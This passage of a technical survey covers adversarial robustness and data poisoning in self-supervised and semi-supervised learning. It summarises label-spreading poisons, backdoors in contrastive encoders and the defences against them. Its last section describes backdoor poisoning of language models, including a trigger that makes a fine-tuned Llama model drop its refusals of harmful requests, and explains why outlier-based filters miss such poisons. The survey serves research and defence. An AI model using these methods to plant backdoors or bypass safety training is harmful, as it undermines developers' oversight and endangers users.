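Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, kept the labels and gave the network a second task, which was to predict whether an image is upright or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A zebra's stripes look similar either way up, so the network has to learn about shape as well as texture. In adversarial training, the loss on each image becomes

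$$\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) + \tfrac12\,\ell_{\text{rot}}(x+\delta)$$

where $\ell_{\text{rot}}$ is the average cross-entropy of the rotation predictions over the four orientations. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Test | Without rotation task | With rotation task |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples (PGD, 8/255) | 44.8 | 50.4 |
| Common corruptions, average | 72.3 | 76.9 |
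| Training with wrong labels, average | 72.6 | 78.2 |

The first row compares adversarially trained networks. The rotation task lowered their accuracy on unchanged images by 0.7 points. Neither 100 steps of PGD nor a gradient-free attack reduced the benefit. The task added only 1.2 points to TRADES, which was already a stronger defence. Hendrycks and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which appeared a year later.

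The corruption test measured the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on images with 19 kinds of damage, including blur, sensor noise, snow and compression, each at five strengths. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points on Gaussian noise and 11.4 on glass blur, but fell slightly on JPEG compression.

The label-noise figures are averages over 11 noise levels, from no random labels to all random labels. For these experiments, the network first trained on the rotation task alone for 100 epochs, then on both tasks for 40. Part of the gain may come from the short second stage, since longer fine-tuning led to overfitting on wrong labels. Adding the rotation task to a correction method that uses trusted labels for 5% of the data also reduced that method's average error from 14.6% to 10.5%. Doubling the trusted labels without the rotation task reduced it to 11.6%.

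Pre-training on other data can also improve robustness. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports that adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy about 10 percentage points above the previous best.

### Adversarial contrastive learning

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained an encoder against attacks without using any labels. Their method, RoCL, does the following with each image $x$:

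1. Make two altered copies, $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$, for example by cropping and recolouring.
2. Find a perturbation $\delta$ of the first copy, within the limit, that makes the contrastive loss as high as possible.
3. Train the encoder to give all three versions similar representations.

In the earlier example of the contrastive loss, an attack that exchanges the partner's similarity of 0.9 with another image's 0.1 raises the loss from 0.34 to 1.94. The encoder then takes the perturbed copy for a different image. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(a,P)$ is the contrastive loss for a copy $a$ with partners $P$, the training loss is

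$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(t(x),\{t'(x),\,t(x)+\delta\}\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(t(x)+\delta,\{t'(x)\}\big)$$

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, developed a similar method, ACL. It adds the contrastive loss of an ordinary pair to that of a pair in which both copies are perturbed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(t(x),\{t'(x)\}\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(t(x)+\delta_1,\{t'(x)+\delta_2\}\big)$$

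In the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's features, ACL uses separate settings for ordinary and perturbed images. With an ordinary linear classifier and the settings for perturbed images, accuracy was 79.8% without an attack and 30.3% under PGD at 8/255. Switching to the settings for ordinary images, with all other encoder weights unchanged, raised accuracy without an attack to 91.0% but reduced accuracy under PGD to 0.2%.

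Kim and colleagues reported that RoCL with an ordinary linear classifier reached 40.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 0.6% for SimCLR and 44.5% for supervised adversarial training. Training the linear classifier adversarially raised RoCL's accuracy to 47.7%. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy only from 40.3% to 39.7%, so the 20-step attack seemed to have nearly converged.

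*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) repeated the comparison using AutoAttack and added its own method, AdvCL. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. "Fine-tuned" means that the whole network was adversarially trained with labels after pre-training.

| Pre-training | Linear classifier, PGD | Linear classifier, AutoAttack | Fine-tuned, AutoAttack |
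|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, adversarial | 44.4 | 42.2 | 46.2 |
| RoCL | 39.5 | 28.4 | 47.9 |
| ACL | 42.9 | 39.1 | 49.3 |
| AdvCL | 50.5 | 42.6 | 49.8 |

AutoAttack lowered RoCL's accuracy by 11 points, so running more steps of the same attack had given false reassurance. When Kim and colleagues doubled the limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length from 0.25 to 0.5, RoCL's accuracy fell only from 66.4% to 63.8%, while that of TRADES fell from 68.1% to 57.9%. They present RoCL's small drop as robustness to attacks that it had not trained on, but the attack may have become stuck.

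AdvCL perturbs the original image instead of a crop, because attacks at test time apply to whole images. Adding the perturbed image to two ordinary copies gave 50.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.5% when the perturbed views were altered copies. AdvCL also trains on pseudo-labels obtained by clustering the features of a second encoder. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022) points out that this encoder was trained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. The extra data probably explain little of the result, since using a second encoder trained only on CIFAR-10 gave 50.1%.

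With a linear classifier, the best label-free encoder only matched supervised adversarial training under AutoAttack. After fine-tuning with labels, the label-free methods outperformed supervised adversarial training by two to four points.

Most of this benefit depends on the perturbations. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, adversarial fine-tuning from random weights reached 49.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.0% after ordinary SimCLR pretraining and 52.8% after ACL. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) likewise concludes that contrastive learning alone doesn't help. RoCL was a less reliable starting point. In Kim and colleagues' smaller network, adversarial fine-tuning after RoCL reached 40.8%, compared with 44.5% for adversarial training from scratch. It reached 49.7% only when they kept a self-supervised loss during fine-tuning.

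Adversarial pre-training helps most when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues used ACL before semi-supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With 10% of the images labelled, accuracy under PGD was 51.1%, compared with 50.4% for UAT++. With 1% labelled, it was 50.7%, compared with 30.5% for UAT++. Better pseudo-labels probably explain the difference, since 87% were correct after ACL and only 38% with UAT++.

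Training also requires a strong enough attack. BYORL reached only 1.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 when it trained against five steps of PGD, but 43.4% with 40 steps. ACL also used five steps and still produced robust encoders, so the number of steps needed depends on the method. On ImageNet, BYORL reached 45.4% at a limit of 4/255, close to the best supervised result at the time, 47.0%.

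### Weakly supervised contrastive adversarial training

Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, argue that ordinary attacks leave too many misleading features unchanged. Suppose a network recognises digits partly by their colour and size. If the attack changes only the colour, training still lets the network rely on size. Their method, WSCAT, therefore looks for a perturbation that solves

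$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}\big(x+\delta,\,P(x)\big)$$

Here $P(x)$ contains the images in the batch that the current classifier assigns to the same class as $x$, and the contrastive loss is averaged over them. The first term changes the prediction, and the second pushes the representation away from the whole class. The classifier's predictions provide the "weak supervision", so the attack also works on unlabelled images. If $\beta$ is too large, the attack also damages the features that define the class, so Zhang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ on held-out labelled images.

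Training minimises this quantity together with cross-entropy on true labels and on pseudo-labels from Mean Teacher, a semi-supervised method. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack at 8/255. PUAT is an earlier method that trains a generator to produce adversarial examples.

| Data | Labelled images | TRADES, labelled only | Robust self-training | PUAT | WSCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
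| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 of 50,000 | 25.4 | 42.9 | 44.5 | 52.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 of 50,000 | 11.3 | 16.6 | 17.4 | 21.9 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes at 32×32 pixels | 10,000 of 126,100 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

WSCAT classified 80.9% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 73.2% for robust self-training. On attacked images, its lead was 12.4 percentage points against PGD but 9.3 against AutoAttack.

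Much of WSCAT's improvement over robust self-training comes from better pseudo-labels. Zhang and colleagues combined accuracy without an attack and under four attacks into one score. On CIFAR-10, WSCAT scored 59.4 and robust self-training 49.2. WSCAT's score fell to 54.9 when it used pseudo-labels from ordinary training, as robust self-training does, but only to 57.8 when a plain contrastive loss replaced the class-based term. Zhang and colleagues did not compare WSCAT with encoders pre-trained using methods such as ACL, which would be strong competitors with so few labels.

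### Common corruptions and adversarial examples

High accuracy on corrupted images doesn't imply robustness to attack. In the rotation experiments, a network with ordinary training had 72.3% accuracy on common corruptions and 0.0% under PGD attack. In the example with 3,072 weights, halving every weight would reduce the effect of random noise from 0.17 to 0.09, but the attacker could still move the feature by 4.8.

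Robustness to perturbations within 8/255 often does not cover blur, fog and snow because, like the masks and colour shifts described earlier, they can change pixel values by more than that.

It is less clear whether an improvement on corruptions predicts an improvement under PGD. The rotation experiments can't settle this, because the gain on corruptions came from ordinary networks and the gain under PGD from adversarially trained ones. Jiang and colleagues measured both on the same pair of networks, one pre-trained with ACL and the other with Selfie, an earlier self-supervised method. After adversarial fine-tuning, the ACL network was 3.0 points better under PGD and 2.4 points better on average against 19 "unforeseen attacks", which appear to be the corruption types from the rotation experiments, but it was 0.2 points worse on Gaussian noise. This is weak evidence that the two gains occur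 together, because it comes from a single pair of adversarially fine-tuned networks.

Gains against one attack may not carry over to others. When Kim and colleagues trained RoCL's linear classifier adversarially, accuracy rose by 7.4 points under the attack used in training. It fell by 1.9 points under an attack that limited the sum of all pixel changes, although that test may have been too weak to measure the effect well.

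### Attacks on large pre-trained encoders

Developers often train a small classifier on top of a large, frozen public encoder. Anyone can download the encoder and compute its gradients, even without access to the classifier. Some of these encoders, such as DINOv2, learned from images alone, while others, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learned from images with captions.

*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) tests CLIP and two other large encoders against PGD and a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step. It reports that small perturbations lowered performance.

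A larger encoder isn't necessarily more robust. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared DINOv2 encoders with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters under PGD at 8/255. The task was to spot abnormal images after seeing four normal examples. The smallest encoder did best, and its lead was larger under attack than without one. One explanation the paper offers is that deeper networks amplify small changes in the input. All three encoders used the paper's own defence, so the result may not hold for undefended ones.

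*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) presents more favourable evidence for self-supervision. It attacked detectors of AI-generated images based on the image encoders CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin. Perturbing only the encoder's output features had limited effect, but attacks that also optimised through a linear layer on top worked much better. Against DINOv2, the attack success rate never exceeded 62%, even with PGD and full access to the detector, though that is still too high for a dependable defence. The paper attributes DINOv2's resistance to the stability of self-supervised features, but self-supervision can't be a sufficient explanation because the BYOL encoder was also self-supervised and had no robustness.

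An encoder's robustness can also vary between tasks, so a test on classification alone can miss a greater weakness on another task. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), attacks reduced the ImageNet classification accuracy of the baseline, a frozen supervised encoder, from 76.1% to 34.5%. Its score on segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, fell from 74.2 to 16.5.

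A model that already contains a frozen encoder is difficult to defend. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) put adversarially trained encoders into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and also tried adversarial training within LLaVA. It reports robustness gains against attacks with full access to the model.

*Dithering Defense* (2026) considers PaliGemma, a similar model with a frozen SigLIP encoder, and argues that adversarial training would require retraining the whole model. It instead proposes rounding the image's pixel values to a few levels before encoding and spreading the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. This leaves the encoder unchanged, but like any defence that rounds pixel values, it needs testing with an adaptive attack.

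## Poisoning of the unlabelled data

An attacker can also corrupt an encoder, or a classifier that learns from pseudo-labels, by adding images to its unlabelled training data. Deleting suspect labels, as DivideMix and the decoupled defence do, doesn't remove poisoned images that never had labels. The certificate for SS-DPA doesn't apply either, because it assumes that nobody has tampered with the images.

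Unlabelled images are useful because developers can collect them from the web without paying anyone to examine them. Carlini (2021) points out in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that anyone willing to pay for a person to inspect every image might as well have the images labelled. It would be quicker to check only whether a picture shows a dog, for example, than to name the breed, but many poisons would pass that check. Spot checks can also miss the poisons. If 50 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has more than a one in three chance of containing none of them.

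### How a guessed label spreads

Carlini's attack makes a classifier give one chosen image a chosen wrong label. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a photograph of a frog as a bird. The attacker adds this photograph to the unlabelled data, along with a series of images that change gradually from a labelled photograph of a bird into the frog.

The network first learns the labelled bird. The next image in the series is almost identical, so the network soon labels it "bird" with high confidence, and the algorithm then treats this prediction as a true label. Training on it raises the network's confidence that the following image is a bird too, and this repeats along the series until the network labels the frog a bird. In one run, the network recognised the starting image after about ten epochs and began to give the target the attacker's label around epoch 80. Sometimes the process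 stops partway, even 90% of the way along the series, and the attack fails.

Semi-supervised learning normally spreads labels from a few labelled images to the unlabelled images around them. Many neighbours influence the label of an ordinary image, whereas the label of a poisoned image depends mostly on the other poisoned images.

Carlini tested three algorithms that train on guessed labels. DivideMix uses MixMatch for its semi-supervised stage, while UDA and FixMatch train the network to give the same answer for heavily distorted copies of an image. The table shows how many attacks out of eight succeeded. CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset each had 40 labelled images, and STL-10, a set of larger photographs, had 1,000.

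| Algorithm | CIFAR-10, 0.1% poisoned | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | House numbers, 0.1% | House numbers, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or about 50 images on CIFAR-10, was enough for 67% of the attacks to succeed. Clean-label attacks with the same aim need to poison about 1% of a labelled dataset. Part of the difference may be that the attacker can add the target itself to the unlabelled data, whereas in a labelled dataset an annotator would have labelled it correctly.

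These attacks assumed that the attacker knew at least one of the labelled images. Without that knowledge, 24 of 48 attacks succeeded when Carlini poisoned 1% of the data. All 48 made the network misclassify the target, but often as a class other than the one the attacker wanted.

Carlini made only eight attempts per setting because a single FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 took 20 hours on a graphics processor. In a larger test, he trained 1,600 networks on half the unlabelled data for a quarter of the usual time, and 51% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was about 85% when the attacker wanted labels such as "bird" or "cat", but 25% for "horse". Some images were also much easier to attack than others, and Carlini could not explain why.

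### Better algorithms are easier to poison

Across all datasets and poisoning levels, including 0.2%, attacks succeeded in 67 of 72 attempts against FixMatch and 50 of 72 against MixMatch, which is usually less accurate. These attempts reused the same images, so they are weaker evidence than 72 independent trials. Attacks on four older algorithms rarely succeeded, but those algorithms were at most about 60% accurate.

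Carlini then made the three newer algorithms less accurate by training smaller networks for fewer steps, and the attacks succeeded less often. Carlini suggests that a better algorithm learns more from unlabelled data, so it also learns more from poisons. However, shorter training also gives a label less time to spread along the series, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

Adding labels improves accuracy and can also make poisoning less effective, because the network relies less on guessed labels. With 0.1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack on MixMatch succeeded five times out of eight with 40 labels but only once with 4,000. Against FixMatch, it succeeded seven times out of eight with either number of labels.

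### Watching predictions during training

The way a label spreads also gives the defender a signal. If one image's prediction depends on another's, it should change in the same way shortly afterwards. Let $\Delta_k(u)$ be the change in the predicted probabilities for image $u$ at epoch $k$. Apart from a term for the final predictions, Carlini's defence compares two unlabelled images by computing

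$$\sum_k \big\|\Delta_k(u_i)-\Delta_{k+1}(u_j)\big\|^2$$

A low value means that $u_j$ changes as $u_i$ did one epoch earlier. The defence averages the five lowest values for each image, removes images whose average is unusually low, and trains a new network on the rest.

In a typical run, clean images averaged about 0.02, while every poisoned image was below 0.0002. The defence separated poisoned from clean images perfectly in every test where the attack had succeeded. Where the attack had failed, the defence found every poisoned image but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The clean images closest to being removed were near-duplicates of one another, so losing them would do little harm.

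This defence needs no trusted data beyond the labelled set, but it doubles the training time. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat it. To do so, an attacker would have to keep the poisons from following one another so closely, which might also stop the label from spreading. Clustering images by their pixel values also removed the poisons, but Carlini notes that small shifts or colour changes could defeat that filter.

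### Backdoors that rely on correct guesses

An attacker can plant a backdoor even when the pseudo-labels are correct. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) add a faint pattern to unlabelled images of the attacker's chosen class. If that class is "cat", the network first labels the poisoned images correctly because it recognises the cats. As it continues to train on them, it learns to rely on the pattern, which is a simpler cue for "cat" than fur and ears. At test time, it classifies a truck with the pattern as a cat.

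The attacker knew the algorithm and the classes but had no access to the labelled data or the network's design. The attacker poisoned at most 0.2% of the training data, or 100 images on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was above 80% in 14 of the 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset in the main results, and between 50% and 57% in the other four. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

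Attacks designed for labelled data did much worse. On CIFAR-10, the clean-label attack Narcissus succeeded every time against ordinary supervised training but at most 2.2% of the time against five semi-supervised algorithms. Its trigger is a delicate pattern that stops working when the algorithm distorts the image, so the network doesn't guess the label the attacker needs. Cropping and covering parts of an image also remove many small patch triggers. A semi-supervised method can therefore look safe in tests that use only older attacks.

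In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Connor and Emanuele (2022) studied how the guessed labels affect a backdoor. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and poisoned 1% of the data with a conspicuous trigger that survives cropping. Their strongest attacks had an average success rate of 96.9%.

They also compared FixMatch with supervised training on the same kinds of poison. When the poisoned images carried only the trigger, the attack succeeded 73.7% of the time against FixMatch and 32.9% against supervised training. Perturbing the images by up to 8/255 per pixel value, which makes their ordinary content harder to recognise, raised these rates to 93.6% and 82.6%. Stronger perturbations still helped the attack on supervised training but made the attack on FixMatch fail. The network then assigned many different labels to the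 poisoned images, so the trigger no longer predicted a single class.

This dependence on consistent guesses limits the attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoning too many images made their backdoor less effective, because some of them received other labels. In one of Connor and Emanuele's tests, making a quarter of the poisons much harder to recognise defeated an attack that had worked.

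The backdoor also forms suddenly. Connor and Emanuele saw the attack's success rate stay low for much of training and then rise rapidly as nearly all the poisoned images switched to the attacker's class. They suggest removing images whose pseudo-labels change abruptly, but leave this defence to future work.

### Why defences for labelled data fail

Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for unusual groups among images with the same label. Both methods need labels, and pseudo-labels are an unreliable substitute because they change during training. The decoupled defence looks for images whose labels differ from those of their neighbours, but a poisoned cat image with the pseudo-label "cat" has the same label as other cat images.

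Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on the loss falling faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, the heavy distortions used in semi-supervised training kept the two losses close, so the defence could not use them to tell the images apart.

Other defences repair the network after training. Fine-tuning trains it further on clean labelled images. Fine-pruning removes units that clean images don't activate, then fine-tunes the network. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activations. The table gives accuracy / attack success rate in per cent, with 0.2% of the data poisoned.

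| Defence | CIFAR-10, FixMatch | CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch | House numbers, FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 / 88.1 | 90.6 / 84.3 | 94.5 / 97.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.9 / 81.5 | 90.7 / 76.8 | 93.4 / 95.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 91.7 / 82.6 | 88.9 / 81.8 | 95.1 / 98.1 |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.4 / 64.0 | 87.1 / 61.3 | 82.3 / 92.1 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 93.2 / 89.3 | 90.0 / 86.1 | 94.0 / 97.1 |

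Shejwalkar and colleagues fine-tuned on the labelled images already used for training, typically only 100. A developer with many more clean labels might get better results, but would also have less need for semi-supervised learning.

They also tried STRIP, which checks each input at test time by altering it heavily and flagging it if the prediction hardly changes. STRIP found over 90% of triggered inputs for FixMatch on house numbers, where the backdoor almost always worked, but failed in the other three combinations tested. There the attack succeeded in only 80% to 90% of cases, so the trigger apparently didn't dominate the prediction enough for STRIP to detect it.

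### Filtering, obstructing and diluting the trigger

The 2025 defence in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* changes training instead of trying to identify the poisoned images. It has three parts:

- Filtering blurs every image slightly, because the triggers that work best against semi-supervised learning are fine repeating patterns.
- Obstruction trains the network on classes an unlabelled image probably does *not* belong to. A trigger can easily become a shortcut to "cat", but learning to rule out all nine other classes is harder.
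- Dilution blends unlabelled images with labelled ones, much as MixMatch does, but always gives the labelled image at least half the weight, so the trigger appears alongside labels from every class.

The method starts with obstruction because a backdoor tends to form early in training. Once the network has learned more about the ordinary content of the images, the method adds dilution and goes back to using pseudo-labels. Across several attacks and algorithms, the average attack success rate fell from 84.7% to 1.8%.

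The table shows what each part contributes when FixMatch faces the attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues. It gives accuracy / attack success rate in per cent.

| Parts used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 / 93.8 | 71.1 / 91.8 |
| Filtering | 92.6 / 8.9 | 59.4 / 11.2 |
| Obstruction | 86.4 / 1.2 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Dilution | 93.9 / 26.7 | 70.4 / 53.8 |
| Filtering and obstruction | 84.1 / 0.4 | 51.3 / 0.3 |
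| All three | 93.4 / 2.5 | 65.4 / 3.2 |

Obstruction protects more than any other single part of the defence but lowers accuracy considerably, and dilution restores much of the loss. The paper's claim that the defence doesn't sacrifice accuracy roughly holds for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell by almost six points. Blurring removes useful detail from such small images.

The method needs a clean labelled set (100 to 4,000 images in these tests) but no verified unlabelled data. The main experiments used existing attacks, so they don't show whether a smoother trigger, chosen to survive the blur, would work. Such a trigger might still fail, because obstruction worked well without blurring. The paper also proves that training on excluded classes can lead to the same best classifier as ordinary training, but this result concerns accuracy and doesn't limit the success of a backdoor.

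### How a trigger becomes a feature of an encoder

Self-supervised encoders learn which things occur together, without guessing labels. Suppose an attacker puts a small patch on many photographs of dogs. When one random crop of a photograph contains the patch and another contains the dog's head, contrastive training makes their representations similar, so the encoder learns to represent the patch like a dog. Even if a developer later trains a classifier on this encoder using only clean labelled images, the classifier will tend to label a cat with the patch as a dog.

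The decoupled defence works best when only false labels connect the trigger to a class. Here the trigger appears with one kind of content, so removing labels doesn't break the connection. Cropping doesn't break it either, because only one of the two crops has to contain the trigger.

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, argue that earlier attacks were weak because a triggered image keeps its own content. A panda with the patch still looks largely like a panda to the encoder. Let $u$ be the direction that represents dogs. The representation $v$ of the triggered panda has a component of size $a$ along $u$ and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. Its similarity to a dog is

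$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

If $a=0.6$ and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the remainder raises the similarity to 0.83 without strengthening the link between the patch and dogs. The attack therefore also trains the encoder to ignore the other content of triggered images.

The attacker has some images of the target class and some other images from a similar source, and can add poisoned images amounting to at most about 0.5% of the training data. The attacker doesn't know the encoder's design or the training method. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 100 ImageNet classes with about 650 poisoned images, with a column for each of four self-supervised methods. SSLBKD and CorruptEncoder are earlier poisoning attacks, while BadEncoder assumes that the attacker controls the training.

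| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLBKD | 50.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| CorruptEncoder | 55.1 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 42.1 |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 | 64.8 |
| BadEncoder | 97.1 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 95.1 |

Accuracy on ordinary images remained close to that of a clean encoder. The attack also worked on encoders that learn from images with captions. With 250 poisoned pairs in a training set of 50,000, it succeeded every time.

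A high attack success rate doesn't always prove that poisoning worked. BLTO, an earlier attack, succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, but its trigger looks so much like the target class to a network that the attack succeeded 80% to 90% of the time even on encoders trained on clean data. Poisoning the data added only 9 to 18 percentage points.

An encoder trained without labels is not always more vulnerable than a supervised one. When Chen and colleagues trained supervised networks on the SSLBKD poisons, the attack succeeded 24.8% of the time on ImageNet, less often than against any of the four self-supervised methods. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 80.9% of the time, compared with 40% to 69% for the self-supervised methods.

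Other attacks start with a poisoned encoder instead of poisoned data. In *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker trains the encoder and supplies it to others. A second network generates a different, barely visible trigger for each image, and training keeps the representations of triggered images statistically similar to those of clean ones. The paper reports high success rates on five datasets and resistance to common defences. This attacker has far more power than someone who can only post images online. The attack works only if the victim accepts an encoder from an untrusted source, and the victim could not detect it by inspecting their own data.

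### Protecting an encoder

Random cropping pairs a view containing the trigger with one containing the target content, so a defender could restrict it. In Chen and colleagues' test, training without random cropping reduced their attack's success rate from 82.3% to 0.9%, but accuracy fell from 66.1% to 36.1%. Keeping the crops large reduced the success rate to 0.5% and accuracy to 42.9%. This defence needs no trusted data, but it makes the encoder much less useful.

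Detectors were less consistent. DECREE, which tries to tell whether an encoder has a backdoor, scored 0.96 against the attack on CIFAR-10 but only 0.31 on the ImageNet images, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. DeDe, which looks for triggered images, fell from 0.87 to 0.58. A defender who tested these detectors only on small images would greatly overestimate them.

Distillation gave much stronger protection. It trains a new encoder to reproduce the old encoder's behaviour on clean images. The trigger never appears in these images, so the new encoder is unlikely to learn the old one's response to it. With clean subsets of 5%, 10% or 25% of the data, Chen and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to below 1%, but accuracy again fell substantially.

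Even the smallest of these subsets contains about 6,500 images, roughly ten times the number of poisons. Someone has to verify them or obtain them from a trusted source, which brings back part of the effort that unlabelled data was supposed to avoid. A filter that chooses the clean subset automatically would have to leave out nearly all the poisons, and an attacker could try to evade it. An adaptive attack weakened DEFUSE, the 2026 defence for self-supervised encoders, and its protection recovered only in part.

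## Contaminated data in language-model training

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that comes mostly from the web. Nobody checks most of this text, so anyone who can publish online can try to poison it. Trimming, Sever and DORO all assume that the defender can set an upper bound on the fraction of data that is contaminated. In a set of 50,000 photographs, a contamination fraction of 0.1% is 50 images, which one person could easily make. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, the same fraction is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers had to control a fixed fraction of the data, larger models would be harder to poison because they are trained on more data.

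### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the training sets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

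Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted it as a success if perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at all four model sizes, but with 100 the attack failed.

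The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their shares of the smallest and largest models' training sets were

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{12\times 10^9}\approx 0.0035\%, \qquad \frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260\times 10^9}\approx 0.00016\%$$

The largest model saw about 22 times as much clean text per poisoned document, but the backdoor still worked.

A second experiment resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many of them in the same batch made each one less effective, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

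The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example answers. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. With $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, the attack success rate roughly followed

$$0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, a 50% success rate takes 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 20 in a dataset of 100,000. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned to switch languages, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

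These counts depend on the training settings. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate 16-fold reduced the number of examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The design of the Llama experiment also makes a constant count more likely. The additional clean data were ordinary instructions, while the number of harmful requests with refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. Enlarging the dataset therefore added no refusals, and real safety training might require more poisoned examples.

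Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters, a size that today's largest models far exceed, or for behaviours harder than writing gibberish, such as writing vulnerable code. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

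Further training can weaken these backdoors. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 or more examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of the language-switching attack to below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero on Pythia. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose training data to oppose it.

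### What the count means for outlier defences

$\varepsilon$ is 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, so a bound proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, like Sever's, is 4.7 times tighter. The backdoor remains despite the tighter bound because the bound covers average loss on clean text, where the trigger hardly ever appears.

If the poisoned documents have typical losses, trimming 1% of the largest training set discards 2.6 billion tokens but only two or three of the 250 poisoned documents. The gibberish attack may be easier to trim because no model can predict random tokens, so their loss stays high, whereas fluent poison does not stand out in this way.

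Small shares also weaken the guarantee for spectral signatures. If we treat the whole training set as one class, Tran and colleagues' condition requires the average representations of clean and poisoned documents to be about $400\sigma$ apart for the smallest model and $1{,}900\sigma$ apart for the largest. The filter might work with less separation, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

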